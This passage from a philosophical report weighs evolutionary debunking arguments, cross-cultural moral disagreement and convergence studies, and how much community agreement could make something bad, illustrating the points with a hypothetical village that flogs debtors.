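4. If it is, our ancestors must have had more descendants because they could grasp those truths, and this is a poor scientific explanation.
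5. So realists can't give a satisfactory account of how natural selection has influenced our values.

Street supports the first step by pointing out that people nearly everywhere value their own survival, feel special obligations to their children and think they should return favours. Animals that were indifferent to their young would have left few descendants. She thinks people inherit basic tendencies, some of which we share with chimpanzees, rather than moral judgements themselves, and that these tendencies shape the judgements people later make. If we had evolved more like lions, men might feel that they *ought* to kill other men's infants, and women might not hold it against them. She admits that this history is speculative, and claims only that its outlines are certain enough to be worth exploring.

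Street compares the possibility in the third step to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which could arrive only by luck. Street argues that we could not rely on careful reflection to correct our value judgements, because we can test each one only against the others. If selection distorted most of them, we would be, in Street's words, "sorting through contaminated materials with contaminated tools".

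The fourth step concerns what Street calls the tracking account, which holds that natural selection favoured people who could recognise truths about value. Animals benefit from noticing fires and predators because these can kill them, but an irreducible moral truth can't physically harm anyone. Street thinks our ancestors benefited from caring for their children simply because the children then survived, much as they benefited from the reflex that pulls a hand away from something hot.

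She doesn't appeal to independent truths about value, and her explanation also covers judgements many of us now reject. People everywhere tend to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group. That habit could have led our ancestors to direct their help to relatives and people likely to return favours. Defenders of the tracking account would have to say that outsiders really do deserve worse treatment, or find another explanation.

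Naturalists might reply that badness is harm, and that our ancestors certainly needed to notice harm. Street objects that to know badness is harm, naturalists have to rely on moral judgements about particular cases, and selection has influenced those judgements. It is also hard to see how knowing what badness consists in could have helped anyone survive.

Street defines realism more narrowly than this report defines objectivism, because her realist must hold that what is bad is independent of desires and dislikes as well as of *moral* attitudes. She argues that pain is bad at least partly because the creature in pain has an unreflective aversion to it, and counts this against realism. An objectivist can accept this claim about pain, since disliking a sensation isn't a moral attitude. But the objectivist must still explain how we know that whatever creatures dislike in this way is bad, and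 Street can raise her dilemma against that explanation.

Street adds that her argument doesn't depend on Darwin, because any good explanation of our values that leaves out independent truths raises the same problem. In some cases, history could make the argument much less speculative. Suppose the villagers approve of flogging because the moneylenders have run the only school for a century, while people in similar villages with other schools condemn it. The villagers would then have a specific reason to doubt their opinion, if they think its truth doesn't depend on what they accept.

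### Explaining the match through survival

Some objectivists think that moral beliefs and moral truths match without affecting each other, much as two clocks can show the same time because one clockmaker set both. Enoch (2010) calls this match a pre-established harmony, and philosophers call whatever links the beliefs to the truths a third factor.

In Enoch's version, the third factor is survival. Natural selection favoured creatures that valued what helped them survive. If survival is at least somewhat good, those creatures would tend to value things that really were good, even though none of them had detected the goodness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version in which cooperation and social bonds have independent value. If either version is right, Street's fourth step is mistaken, because selection could be related to truths about value without anyone tracking them.

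Critics object that Enoch assumes a truth about value when he says that survival is good. We would believe this whether or not it was true, since creatures that didn't value survival would have died out. Street's lion-like people could reason the same way. They could assume that killing other men's infants is good, point out that selection made them think so, and conclude that their moral beliefs are reliable.

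Enoch's defenders can reply that we make similar assumptions about eyesight. We explain why eyesight is reliable by saying that our ancestors needed to see predators, but we know about predators partly through eyesight. Huemer's defenders can give much the same reply about trusting appearances.

This is a fair reply, but the ability to see predators helped our ancestors only because there were predators, whereas selection would have made them value survival even if survival had no value. So Enoch shows that if our basic values are roughly right, this need not be a miracle, but he gives no evidence that they are right.

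Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, defends realism in a similarly limited way. He picks a normative claim and argues that realists can accept one side of Street's dilemma if the claim is true and the other if it is false. He concludes that the dilemma raises no new worries about moral knowledge for realists. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, goes further and defends the tracking account itself against Street's objections. To make that account convincing, someone would have to show how grasping a moral truth helped our ancestors in a way that merely having useful feelings would not.

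Street later compared realists to people who think they have won a lottery, because there are so many values we might have evolved to hold. Dogramaci (2021), in *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?*, replies that the comparison works only if people with those other values would disagree with us. If the lion-like people's word "good" expresses a different concept from ours, their beliefs and ours may both be true. Dogramaci argues that, on some theories of how words and thoughts get their meaning, our moral concepts are almost certain to fit the things we usually apply them to.

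This could protect our moral beliefs, but it could also create a serious problem for objectivists. Dogramaci himself wonders whether ancient Egyptians and Aztecs would have disagreed about human sacrifice. If they would not have, the visitor and the villagers may not disagree about flogging either, but objectivists usually want to say that one side is wrong.

Objectivists can also answer Street as they answered Mackie, by pointing to norms of belief. As Harvard University's *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street’s Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) explains, a common response is that her argument would equally threaten objective reasons for belief. Street accepts that her dilemma probably applies to those reasons too, so this response works only against people who are sure that they don't depend on our attitudes.

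### Does mathematics have the same problem?

We can't observe numbers or their effects, but few people think we should stop believing that 5 + 7 = 12. Harman answers that scientists use mathematics to explain their observations, so those observations indirectly support mathematics. He thinks no one ever needs a purely moral principle to explain an observation.

Mathematics is a better example for objectivists answering Street. Our ancestors had no use for advanced mathematics, yet the abilities they passed on let us form justified beliefs about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers infer that moral beliefs can be justified too, even though evolution shaped our capacity for them.

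Street considers a similar comparison with astrophysics and replies that our ability to do astrophysics grew out of simpler abilities to learn about physical objects, which were useful because they were accurate. The same seems true of counting. An animal that sees three wolves enter a wood and two leave is safer staying out, because one wolf is still there. Objectivists would need to find a simple moral ability that was useful because it was accurate. However, one might say that the wolf matters to the animal and the number doesn't, in which case mathematics is more like morality than it first appears.

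Mathematicians may also have an answer that objectivists can't use. Schechter mentions the view that every consistent mathematical theory correctly describes some part of mathematical reality. If so, mathematicians who avoid contradictions will be right about something. The moral equivalent would be that every coherent moral practice is correct about its own kind of wrongness. A society that thought it wrong to cause pointless suffering except on Tuesdays would then be right in its own sense of "wrong".

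On such a view, moral truths would be easy to know and might still be independent of anyone's opinion, but they would be of little use to someone who has to act. Suppose the magistrate learns that flogging is wrong in the visitor's sense and right in the village's. She still has to choose whether to flog the debtor. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, makes a similar objection to Timothy Williamson's recent defence of realism. He argues that even if we know many mind-independent truths about what we ought to do, that knowledge doesn't settle what to do.

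### The same test for agreement

A village's acceptance of flogging helps to explain why the magistrate orders floggings, why neighbours don't intervene and why children grow up thinking that debtors deserve to be flogged. If being bad is the same thing as violating an accepted standard, badness helps to explain these things too. Schechter says that someone who thinks rightness is whatever one's community would approve of if fully informed can easily answer Harman, because this view adds nothing to the natural facts we already believe in.

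Agreement accounts also seem to escape Street's dilemma. If what is valuable depends on our attitudes, and evolution helped to shape those attitudes, it is no coincidence that we value what is valuable. We can still be wrong, since a judgement may conflict with our other attitudes. But in Street's own example, a person's reasons depend on their own attitudes. So even if her argument succeeds, it supports subjectivism as much as intersubjectivism.

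A more basic problem is that the explanations mention only what the village *accepts*. Suppose the village condemns theft, and its people shun a thief. By Sturgeon's test, the accepted standard helps to explain this, because they wouldn't have shunned him if they had seen nothing wrong with theft. An error theorist can accept that explanation. We can conclude that the *badness* of theft explains the shunning only if we add that theft is bad because the village condemns it. A naturalist who thinks theft is bad because it harms people can explain the shunning by its badness in the same way. The shunning doesn't show which account of badness is right, because each explanation assumes its own account.

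Defenders of the actual-agreement account could support their assumption with moral judgements about particular cases, but evolution and upbringing have shaped those judgements too. If they think badness would depend on acceptance whatever anyone's attitudes were, they must explain how they could know this, as Street asked naturalists to do. If they say the link between badness and acceptance itself depends on a community's attitudes, they avoid her question but risk undermining their account. A village might firmly hold that cruelty is bad because of the suffering it causes, whatever people accept. The village's attitudes would then make badness there depend on suffering, not on acceptance.

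Conditional accounts explain less. A discussion in which debtors had an equal voice can't have caused anything if it never took place. However, if the villagers already believe that nobody should suffer for bad luck, that belief might explain both why some of them look away during a flogging and why they would abolish flogging after a fair discussion. But the more the imagined villagers differ from the real ones, the less their agreement helps explain what happens in the real village.

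### What would count as success

A naturalist might study many villages, some of which gave up flogging debtors. If the practice lasted longest where it did debtors least harm, even after historians accounted for who held power and what people had previously thought about flogging, that would be good evidence that harm can turn people against a practice they once accepted. To support *moral* facts, the naturalist would also have to show that very different practices provoked the same resistance because they were unjust, and that no non-moral description explained the pattern equally well. The study would have to distinguish injustice from what people *thought* was unjust, and researchers can't do that without a moral theory.

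A study of this kind would not help people who believe in irreducible moral facts but think those facts cause nothing. They need a better defence of Enoch's first premise, or some other reason to believe in facts that explain nothing. They also have to show that some of those facts are about what is bad.

Intersubjectivists could look for evidence that morality feels binding because people hold one another accountable, as Julian thinks. Suppose some villages began to let debtors demand explanations and apologies from moneylenders. Julian's explanation would gain support if moneylenders there gradually came to feel that they owed debtors respect, while those in similar villages without the change did not. Researchers would have to check that the moneylenders hadn't simply learned more about how debtors lived, because an objectivist could say that they had discovered a duty they already had.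 Even a clear result would leave open whether the moneylenders owed debtors anything before the practice began.

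## What moral disagreement and convergence between societies show

In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong*, Mackie treats the differences between societies' moral codes as evidence against objective values, which he calls the argument from relativity. He knew that disagreement alone proves little, since scientists disagree too. But he thought that scientists disagree because they speculate from inadequate evidence, while moral codes differ because people live differently. On his view, people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round.

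Philosophers often read this as an inference to the best explanation:

1. Moral codes vary a great deal between societies, between periods, and between groups within a society.
2. Perhaps each code reflects a way of life, or perhaps everyone perceives the same objective values and most people perceive them badly.
3. Ways of life explain the variation better.
4. So we have reason to doubt that objective values exist.

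The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) questions the last step. Even if people approve of monogamy because they practise it, monogamy might still be objectively good. So Mackie's explanation seems only to remove a reason for believing in objective values, as Harman tried to do with the burning cat. The variation would count directly against objectivism only if objectivism made it unlikely, which requires a further assumption about how easily people can discover moral truths. David Wiggins suggested that people will converge on what is true under favourable circumstances. Objectivists can reject this, but they may then have to say that nobody can find out what is bad.

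Intersubjectivism doesn't predict much by itself either. The actual-agreement account is compatible with every society having the same code or each having a different one. It predicts Mackie's pattern only if we add that people tend to accept rules that suit the way they live. Some conditional accounts do predict agreement under the right conditions. Milo's idealised contractors all choose the same principles, so if well-informed, rational people would go on disagreeing about flogging, that would count against his view as much as against objectivism.

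### Explaining disagreement without giving up objectivity

People have disagreed about many things that nobody thinks are matters of opinion. In *A liberal realist answer to debunking skeptics* (2015), Huemer points out that in one ancient Egyptian account the Earth was the child of Sky and Moisture, and that according to the Iroquois the continents formed when a muskrat piled mud on a turtle's back. Geologists now say that plate tectonics formed the continents, and the earlier disagreement didn't show that the question had no answer.

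Objectivists also argue that many moral disagreements come from different factual beliefs or circumstances rather than different moral principles. Two people may disagree about the death penalty only because one thinks it deters murderers and the other doesn't. Two societies may also accept the same principle but live in different conditions, so that polygamy could be acceptable in one and not in the other. Mackie noticed this possibility but didn't think it explained much.

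Other disagreements may come from bias. Nagel and Shafer-Landau suggest that self-interest distorts moral judgement more than scientific judgement, because people resist moral views that condemn what they want to do. This would explain why moneylenders defend flogging, but not why villagers with no money to lend also defend it. Derek Parfit added that people have reasoned about morality independently of religion for only a short time, so it is too early to conclude that they will never agree.

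Some objectivists concede that certain moral questions have no answer, perhaps because the values involved can't be compared. Critics reply that people who had thought carefully about such a question would probably notice that it has no answer and stop holding confident opinions about it. The fiercest disputes among such people don't seem to be about the vaguest questions.

These replies show how objective values could exist despite widespread disagreement. We would need evidence about a particular disagreement to show that it has one of these causes. For example, if the villagers learned that flogging never makes anyone repay and still approved of it, a false belief about its effects couldn't explain their disagreement with the visitor.

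Disagreement may also prevent people from knowing moral truths, even if such truths exist. Sarah McGrath argues that you don't know something if another person denies it and you have no more reason to think that they are mistaken than that you are. If the visitor is no better informed or better at reasoning than the villagers, she may not know that flogging is wrong, even if it is. McGrath applies this argument only to contested questions such as capital punishment and eating meat. It doesn't seem to affect beliefs that nearly everyone shares, such as that pain is bad.

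### Looking for fundamental disagreement

The most troubling disagreements for objectivists would be those that persisted even if nobody were ignorant, biased or confused. Philosophers call these *radical* disagreements. Nobody can observe people free of all three, so researchers look for disagreements that ignorance and bias don't seem to explain.

Richard Brandt's study of the Hopi, which Harman relied on, was an early attempt to test whether moral disagreement comes from disagreement about facts. Brandt concluded that the Hopi and white Americans had different basic moral attitudes, and that their beliefs about non-moral facts couldn't explain the difference. To show this about cruelty to animals, for example, a researcher would have to rule out differences in what the two peoples believed about how much animals feel, what happens to them after death, and anything else relevant. Michele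 Moody-Adams has criticised Brandt's conclusion.

John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich found a more recent example in work by the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett. In 1996, Cohen and Nisbett tried to explain why some kinds of violence are more common among white people in the American South than in the North. They argued that the South has a culture of honour, which permits harsh responses even to minor insults. Many early settlers there were descended from herders in places such as Scotland. A herder known for violent revenge was less likely to lose his cattle to thieves.

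Doris and his co-authors think this difference might persist in ideal circumstances, because neither side seems ignorant of any relevant fact. They admit that the case is tentative. A difference in rates of violence isn't by itself a difference in moral standards, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Cohen and Nisbett's evidence doesn't show that the disagreement would survive careful reflection.

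The history of herding supports Mackie's claim that moral codes grow out of ways of life. But objectivists can reply that where no sheriff would protect a herd, violent revenge might have been the only effective defence, and a northern farmer who moved there might have come to approve of it without changing his basic principles. Descendants who no longer keep cattle might give up the code if they understood where it came from. If they still kept it, that would be better evidence of radical disagreement.

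The herders are not the only evidence for Mackie's explanation. Bentahila, Fontaine and Pennequin (2021) review psychological research in *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* and conclude that each society's moral system depends on factors such as its history, religion, kinship structure and markets. They also think that these different moralities have universal roots in human evolution. An objectivist can accept both claims, since a society's history can influence which moral truths its people notice as well as which moral rules they invent.

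### What sixty societies praise

Anthropologists have also looked for moral agreement. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting property.

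Curry and his co-authors used a large archive of anthropologists' reports. They chose 60 societies from six regions of the world, each with at least 1,200 pages in the archive and a trained ethnographer who had lived there for more than a year. They collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms, then recorded whether each paragraph described any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. Two of the authors coded all the paragraphs, and a third person, who didn't know the hypothesis, coded the 1,426 that they had found relevant.

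People regarded the behaviour as good in 961 of the 962 observations. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of anyone, though seven other paragraphs described the Chuuk as valuing respect for property. In 90% of societies, there was evidence that people valued respect for property. The figure was 78% for helping relatives, 73% for helping the group, 72% for returning favours, 58% for respecting superiors, 53% for bravery and 15% for dividing disputed resources. The low figures may reflect gaps in the reports, since societies described in more paragraphs tended to have more of the seven values.

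The coding may have made agreement between societies easier to find, because the mere mention of "property rights" or "family loyalty" counted as evidence of approval. Before the coders discussed their differences, their codings matched only moderately overall, and poorly on dividing resources because the third coder had included ordinary sharing in that category.

The categories are also very broad. "Returning favours" covers paying debts, taking revenge for an injury, and forgiving people who apologise, so a society that demands revenge and one that urges forgiveness could both count as valuing it. So could a village that flogs debtors and one that lets them pay after the next harvest. Widespread agreement that people should pay their debts therefore doesn't settle what a village may do to someone who can't. In their reply to critics, Curry and colleagues say their theory predicts that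 people will approve of harm when it serves cooperation, as punishment may.

The study also didn't measure how people rank these values when they conflict. In a comment published with it, David Wong gives the example of Confucius, who said a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. The later Confucian Xunzi said a son should follow righteousness rather than his father. Both men valued family and justice. Wong thinks there may be no single correct ranking, which fits his view that several moralities can serve human needs equally well.

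In *Moral universals* (2024), Alfano, Cheong and Curry used a computer to extend the search to 256 societies. They listed words associated with each of the seven values, such as "clan" for family and "equal share" for fairness, and counted how often the words appeared in 9,653 paragraphs about ethics. Using the resulting model, they found signs of group loyalty in 90% of the societies and fairness in 47%, with the other five values in between. Societies' use of moral words differed only slightly by region and by how they got food.

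Word counts are much cruder than reading the paragraphs. The model detected fairness in 58% of the original 60 societies, while the human coders had found it in 15%. It flagged 110 of the 138 paragraphs the coders had marked as valuing family, but also 469 they hadn't. It also can't distinguish "helping your family is good" from "helping your family is bad". So the study is some evidence that people in most societies talk about these subjects, but it adds little evidence that they agree about them.

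When Alfano and his co-authors read some of the paragraphs themselves, they found apparent counterexamples. One anthropologist reported that the !Kung of southern Africa attach no value to fighting and admire healers instead. Another reported that the Pashtun encourage children to steal as a sign of self-reliance. Alfano and his co-authors interpret such cases as conflicts between the seven values, such as courage outweighing property. That may be right, but if a theory can explain every exception this way, the lack of clear exceptions is weaker evidence for it.

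Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected 70,000 responses to three moral dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. They found the same general pattern of preferences in every country, but the strength of those preferences varied considerably.

An objectivist who thinks people can discover moral truths would expect broad agreement on basic matters and more disagreement about difficult ones. An intersubjectivist would expect much the same, because people everywhere have to raise children, share food and deal with thieves, so they are likely to settle on similar rules. Curry and colleagues say that their results give no support to extreme forms of moral relativism. They are right about the claim that moral codes vary without limit, but a standard that every society accepts could still have its authority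 because people accept it.

### Huemer's argument from the spread of liberal values

Huemer thinks that changes in moral opinion are better evidence for objective values than agreement at any one time. He argues that societies have been moving for centuries towards liberalism, by which he means a broad outlook that recognises people as moral equals, respects individual dignity and opposes gratuitous coercion and violence.

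Huemer's examples include slavery, which was once common and is now illegal in every country. No country in 1800 was a democracy by modern standards, but about half were when he wrote. Governments gave up judicial torture, women gained the vote and empires broke up. Europe's annual murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people in 1300 to about 3. He admits that murder rates have many causes but thinks changing attitudes were among them. In 1804 the American vice president killed a former treasury secretary in a duel over some insulting remarks, which would be unthinkable today.

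Huemer argues that the usual rival explanations fail:

- Natural selection works too slowly. The United States abolished its segregation laws in the 1960s, and racists didn't suddenly start having fewer children.
- Peter Singer's idea that reason gradually widens the circle of people we care about doesn't explain enough. Men who fought duels were already inside the circle, and widening it might have meant letting women and children fight duels too.
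- Separate historical causes would make the overall pattern a coincidence. If slavery ended for economic reasons, it is odd that women's suffrage, democracy and opposition to torture spread at around the same time, since they all fit one moral outlook.

Huemer concludes that liberalism spread because it is correct. He thinks people have a limited ability to see moral truths by intuition, much as they can see truths in mathematics, and that over many generations they overcome the biases that interfere with this ability. He accepts that if moral beliefs did not converge even over millennia, we would have reason to doubt either that there are objective moral facts or that we can know them.

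### Hopster's reply

Jeroen Hopster answers that the trends are less of a coincidence than Huemer thinks, because they influenced one another. Slavery was often racist, so opposition to slavery and opposition to racism encouraged each other. Campaigners for racial and sexual equality in the United States borrowed each other's language of rights. Societies also copied and pressured one another. The American Revolution set an example for the French, and governments negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights together after the Second World War.

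Many societies also became richer, healthier and better educated, and traded more, for reasons that had little to do with morality. Hopster thinks that moral rules often help people cooperate, so societies with similar problems tend to adopt similar rules. People also dislike being inconsistent. Once they accept that some people have rights, those who lack them can ask why they don't have them too. None of this requires anyone to detect a moral truth that is independent of human minds.

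Hopster's best example is the abolition of slavery. People had argued against slavery long before the abolitionist movement gained momentum, so he asks why those arguments failed for so long if they expressed an objective truth that people could recognise. He cites historical work by Nigel Pleasants, who argues that abolition succeeded only once wage labour offered a workable alternative.

Huemer could reply that slave-owners had a strong interest in not seeing the truth, and that wage labour weakened that interest. This fits the timing, but it means that the economic change explains much of the moral change. To show that recognising a truth also contributed, an objectivist would need cases where people gave up slavery while it was still profitable and nobody was forcing them to. Even these cases might show only that some people cared more about the enslaved than about profit.

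Hopster also says that his approach, unlike Huemer's, predicts that a society's moral opinions will change when people it used to exclude join the discussion. This happened with slavery, racism and sexism. Conditional accounts that require an equal voice fit this well, because including those people brings a society closer to the kind of agreement they require. But objectivists can also explain the change, because a discussion that includes those people has better evidence. For example, someone who has been flogged knows things about flogging that the magistrate doesn't.

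Even if Hopster's explanation is better than Huemer's, it doesn't establish intersubjectivism, because error theorists and expressivists can also accept everything Hopster says about trade, war and the wish to be consistent.

### Whether values are still converging

Some objectivists make a more general argument from history. Michael Smith argued that people have tended to resolve moral disputes that once seemed hopeless, so we can expect fully rational people to resolve today's disputes too. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* objects that people may have come to agree for reasons that had nothing to do with good arguments, so realists would have to study the history of morality to show that people converged for the right reasons.

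Recent surveys also raise doubts about whether societies' values are converging. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, the psychologists Jackson and Medvedev compared surveys of 406,185 people from 76 national cultures, from 1981 to 2022, and found that values had moved further apart. The sharpest divergence was between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. The values that diverged most concerned homosexuality, euthanasia, children's obedience, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion.

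This divergence is compatible with agreement on Curry's seven values, since most of these questions are about sex and death. It is also weaker evidence against Huemer than it may seem, because if some countries changed their minds before others, opinions would move apart before coming together, as they presumably did when only a few countries had abolished slavery. Huemer's explanation requires the other countries to follow eventually, and forty years may be too short a time to tell whether they will. But the present divergence doesn't support his explanation, and the longer it lasts, the less likely his explanation becomes.

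The surveys are also relevant to whether wealth changes values. The blog post *Testing Moral Progress* argues that growing wealth explains differences in values much better than the gradual discovery of moral truth does. Huemer had objected to one such explanation on the grounds that rich aristocrats in the past were not at all liberal. The post suggests in reply that wealth can affect a whole society differently from the individuals in it. For example, richer people save more than their neighbours, but richer societies don't save more than poorer ones.

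Jackson and Medvedev found that countries with similar incomes per person had similar values, which supports this explanation. But wealth can't explain every difference in values. *Are the world's cultures growing apart?* (2024) reports that Hong Kong and Canada grew richer by similar amounts between 2000 and 2020, yet acceptance of homosexuality rose faster in Canada. Teaching children to work hard also became more important to people in Hong Kong and less important to Canadians.

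### Telling truth, needs and contact apart

Societies might come to agree because they recognise the same truth, because they have the same needs, or because they influence one another. All three may operate at once, but each would have different effects if it acted alone. Suppose several groups of villages start with different opinions about flogging debtors. The table shows which groups we would expect to converge.

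| Cause of agreement | Similar needs, no contact | Different needs, close contact | Different needs, no contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a truth | Converge | Converge | Converge |
| Shared needs | Converge | Don't converge | Don't converge |
| Contact | Don't converge | Converge | Don't converge |

Villages with different needs and no contact are the most informative. In some, lenders might have other ways to recover their money, while in others lending might collapse without flogging. If both kinds of village came to condemn flogging, neither contact nor a shared need for credit would explain it. Researchers would still have to look for other needs the villages shared, such as keeping debtors fit for work. A basic principle, such as that it is wrong to hurt people for fun, would be a better test than flogging, because an objectivist may think flogging is justified in some circumstances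 but not others.

History offers few clear cases of societies reaching the same moral view independently. Slavery was abolished in a world already connected by trade and empire, so it is hard to tell whether societies came to reject it because they recognized a moral truth or because they influenced one another. Curry and his co-authors used a sample designed to reduce the influence of contact between societies, but they say it doesn't remove that influence completely. The societies in the sample also share many needs, so their agreement is no better evidence of a common moral truth than of common problems.

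Researchers could also study what happens when needs change. Suppose a village stops flogging debtors when lenders begin to accept part of the next harvest instead, and starts again when a run of bad harvests leaves debtors with nothing to offer. That would suggest that the villagers' opinion of flogging follows their need for credit. If they still condemned flogging after lending collapsed, their opinion would depend on something else, perhaps a truth they had recognised, or perhaps only habit or sympathy for the debtors.

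An observation that separates objectivism from conditional accounts would be harder to find. Suppose isolated villages with different needs all came to condemn flogging, but only after they had learned its effects and let debtors speak. An objectivist would say that these conditions had helped the villagers discover that flogging was bad. Habermas would have predicted the same result, but he would say that flogging is wrong because people would reject it in a discussion held under those conditions.

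## Which community counts and how its agreement could be shown

Defenders of the actual-agreement account must assume that each society has a moral code, as does anyone who compares the codes of different societies. A village has no mind of its own, so its acceptance of a standard must be a fact about the people who live there. Defenders have to say which of these people count and what they must think or do.

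### Belonging to more than one community

*In 25-Country Survey, Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (Evans, Lesage and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39% of American adults call homosexuality morally wrong, but 59% of American Protestants do. If majority opinion in a community settles what is wrong there, homosexuality is wrong relative to American Protestants but not relative to Americans as a whole. Religion doesn't mark out a single community either. In the same surveys, 93% of Muslims in Indonesia called abortion wrong, compared with a third of Muslims in Israel.

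The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that there is no objective way to divide people into the groups to which moral truth is supposed to be relative, and that choosing a group is itself a morally significant decision. Suppose the magistrate in our village also belongs to a sect that forbids its members to strike anyone. A defender of the actual-agreement account can say that flogging is bad relative to the sect but not to the village, and that there is nothing more to know. That position is consistent, but the magistrate still has to decide what to do with the debtor.

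The magistrate might follow whichever group she identifies with more. Some psychologists explain conformity this way, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) notes that their theory doesn't make clear what happens when someone's identities, such as parent and party member, call for conflicting behaviour. If the magistrate may choose which group's standards bind her, what is bad for her depends on her own choice, which is closer to subjectivism than to intersubjectivism. Otherwise, the defender has to explain why living in the village gives its standards more authority over her than the sect's have.

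### How many people must agree

People disagree even within one group. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that a researcher who calls a moral belief representative of a culture has to treat some members' opinions as authoritative and play down the conflicts among them. Counting everyone's opinion equally avoids this, but then anyone who holds that things are bad because people agree they are needs to say what share of the group has to agree.

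The surveys that Evans and colleagues describe show how much the threshold matters. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked more than 30,000 people in 25 countries about nine kinds of behaviour, including extramarital affairs, gambling, abortion and divorce. It left out one question in India, so there are 224 combinations of a country and a behaviour. More than half of respondents condemned the behaviour in 82 of these, but at least three quarters did so in only 36. Raising the threshold from a bare majority to three quarters would change the verdict in 46 cases. In another 79 cases, a quarter of respondents or fewer condemned the behaviour. In the remaining 109, nearly half the total, the share was between a quarter and three quarters, so there was no strong consensus either way.

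These figures overstate how often people disagree about morality in general, because Pew asked about contested behaviour, not murder or theft. But they may also understate disagreement among people who don't condemn a behaviour. In Australia, 25% said gambling was morally acceptable and 43% said it wasn't a moral issue.

Opinions can also cross a threshold quickly. In 2013, 59% of Kenyans said divorce was wrong, and in 2025 only 30% did. If something is bad when a simple majority agrees that it is, divorce stopped being bad in Kenya at some point between those years.

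The result also depends on whose opinions count. Imagine a version of our village with 1,000 adults, 620 of whom privately disapprove of flogging debtors. By a simple majority, flogging is bad there. Suppose 300 of those 620 are the village's only debtors. If debtors' opinions don't count, only 320 of the remaining 700 adults disapprove, which is 46%, and flogging is no longer bad.

If the village decides whose opinions count, a defender of the agreement view must accept that moneylenders could make flogging permissible by persuading everyone to ignore debtors. To count debtors whatever the village thinks, the defender needs a reason that doesn't come from the village's agreement, much as conditional accounts need a reason to require an equal voice. The defender could define "the village" as all the adults who live there, which works for a small village, but in a society with slaves or recent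 migrants, people may disagree about who belongs to the community.

### Opinions, conduct and guesses about the neighbours

So far I have counted private opinions, but a village's agreement might instead be a matter of how people behave or what they believe the others think.

 Suppose that 850 of the 1,000 villagers believe that most of the others approve of flogging, and that 900 have never objected to it.

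| What counts as acceptance | What the count finds | Is flogging bad in the village? |
|---|---|---|
| Private opinion, simple majority | 620 disapprove | Yes |
| Private opinion, two-thirds majority | 620 disapprove | No |
| Public conduct | 900 never object | No |
| Beliefs about others' opinions | 850 think most people approve | No |

The 850 villagers who believe that most of their neighbours approve of flogging are mistaken, since at most 380 people approve. At least 470 of them must disapprove of it themselves (620 + 850 − 1,000), and at least 520 villagers must disapprove without ever having said so.

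The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, gives a definition of a social norm that helps to explain how this could happen. She applies it to situations in which people's interests partly conflict but they could all gain by cooperating. Slightly simplified, a rule is a social norm in a population if enough people:

1. know that the rule exists and when it applies; and
2. prefer to follow it on condition that they believe enough others follow it, and that enough others expect them to follow it and may punish them if they don't.

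For some people, the expectation is enough without any threat of punishment. The population follows the norm if enough people believe that their conditions for following it are met, and so prefer to comply. Bicchieri doesn't say how many are enough. She thinks the number varies from norm to norm, and that individuals differ in how much conformity they need to see.

A rule can meet this definition even if nobody thinks it is good. Bicchieri gives the example of Muslim women who dislike wearing a veil but believe that most people think they ought to. Each may take the others' veils as a sign of religious conviction and wear her own for fear of disapproval. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, in which people privately hold similar opinions but think their own are unusual.

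Keeping quiet about the floggings could be a norm of this kind. Suppose 800 villagers stay silent only because they expect everyone else to, and expect their neighbours to shun anyone who objects. The village then has a norm that protects flogging, even though most villagers disapprove of it. The counts in the table don't establish that such a norm exists, because some people may be silent because they approve or don't care. A researcher would also need to find out what the silent villagers would do if they learned that others were ready to object.

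Bicchieri distinguishes social norms from moral ones. She thinks a moral norm demands, at least in principle, unconditional commitment, and that other people's conformity isn't normally a good reason to obey it. This distinction creates a difficulty for the actual-agreement account. If being bad means violating a social norm, flogging may not count as bad, because of expectations that rest on a mistake. If it means violating moral standards that most people hold unconditionally, the 620 private opinions seem to be what matters. But it isn't obvious that 620 people who each disapprove in secret have agreed on anything.

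### What Saudi men thought other men believed

People sometimes misjudge other people's opinions. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, studied 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. The men came in groups of about 30 from the same part of the city, and on average each knew 15 of the others in his group. They answered anonymously on their phones whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. They then guessed how many of the others had agreed, with a prize for the closest guess.

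87% agreed, but the average guess was 63%, and 72% of the men guessed too low. In a national survey of about 1,500 married men of the same ages, 82% agreed and 92% underestimated how many others did. To check whether people were giving answers they thought the researchers wanted, Bursztyn and colleagues asked half of this sample only *how many* statements on a list they supported, which concealed their opinion of any single one. Support estimated this way was 80%, almost the same.

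In Riyadh, the researchers told a random half of the men how their group had answered. All the men then chose between a gift card and signing their wives up for a service that helps women find jobs. Of the informed men, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of the others. Three to five months later, 16% of the informed men said their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the others. Slightly more of the informed men's wives had such jobs, 9% against 7%, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

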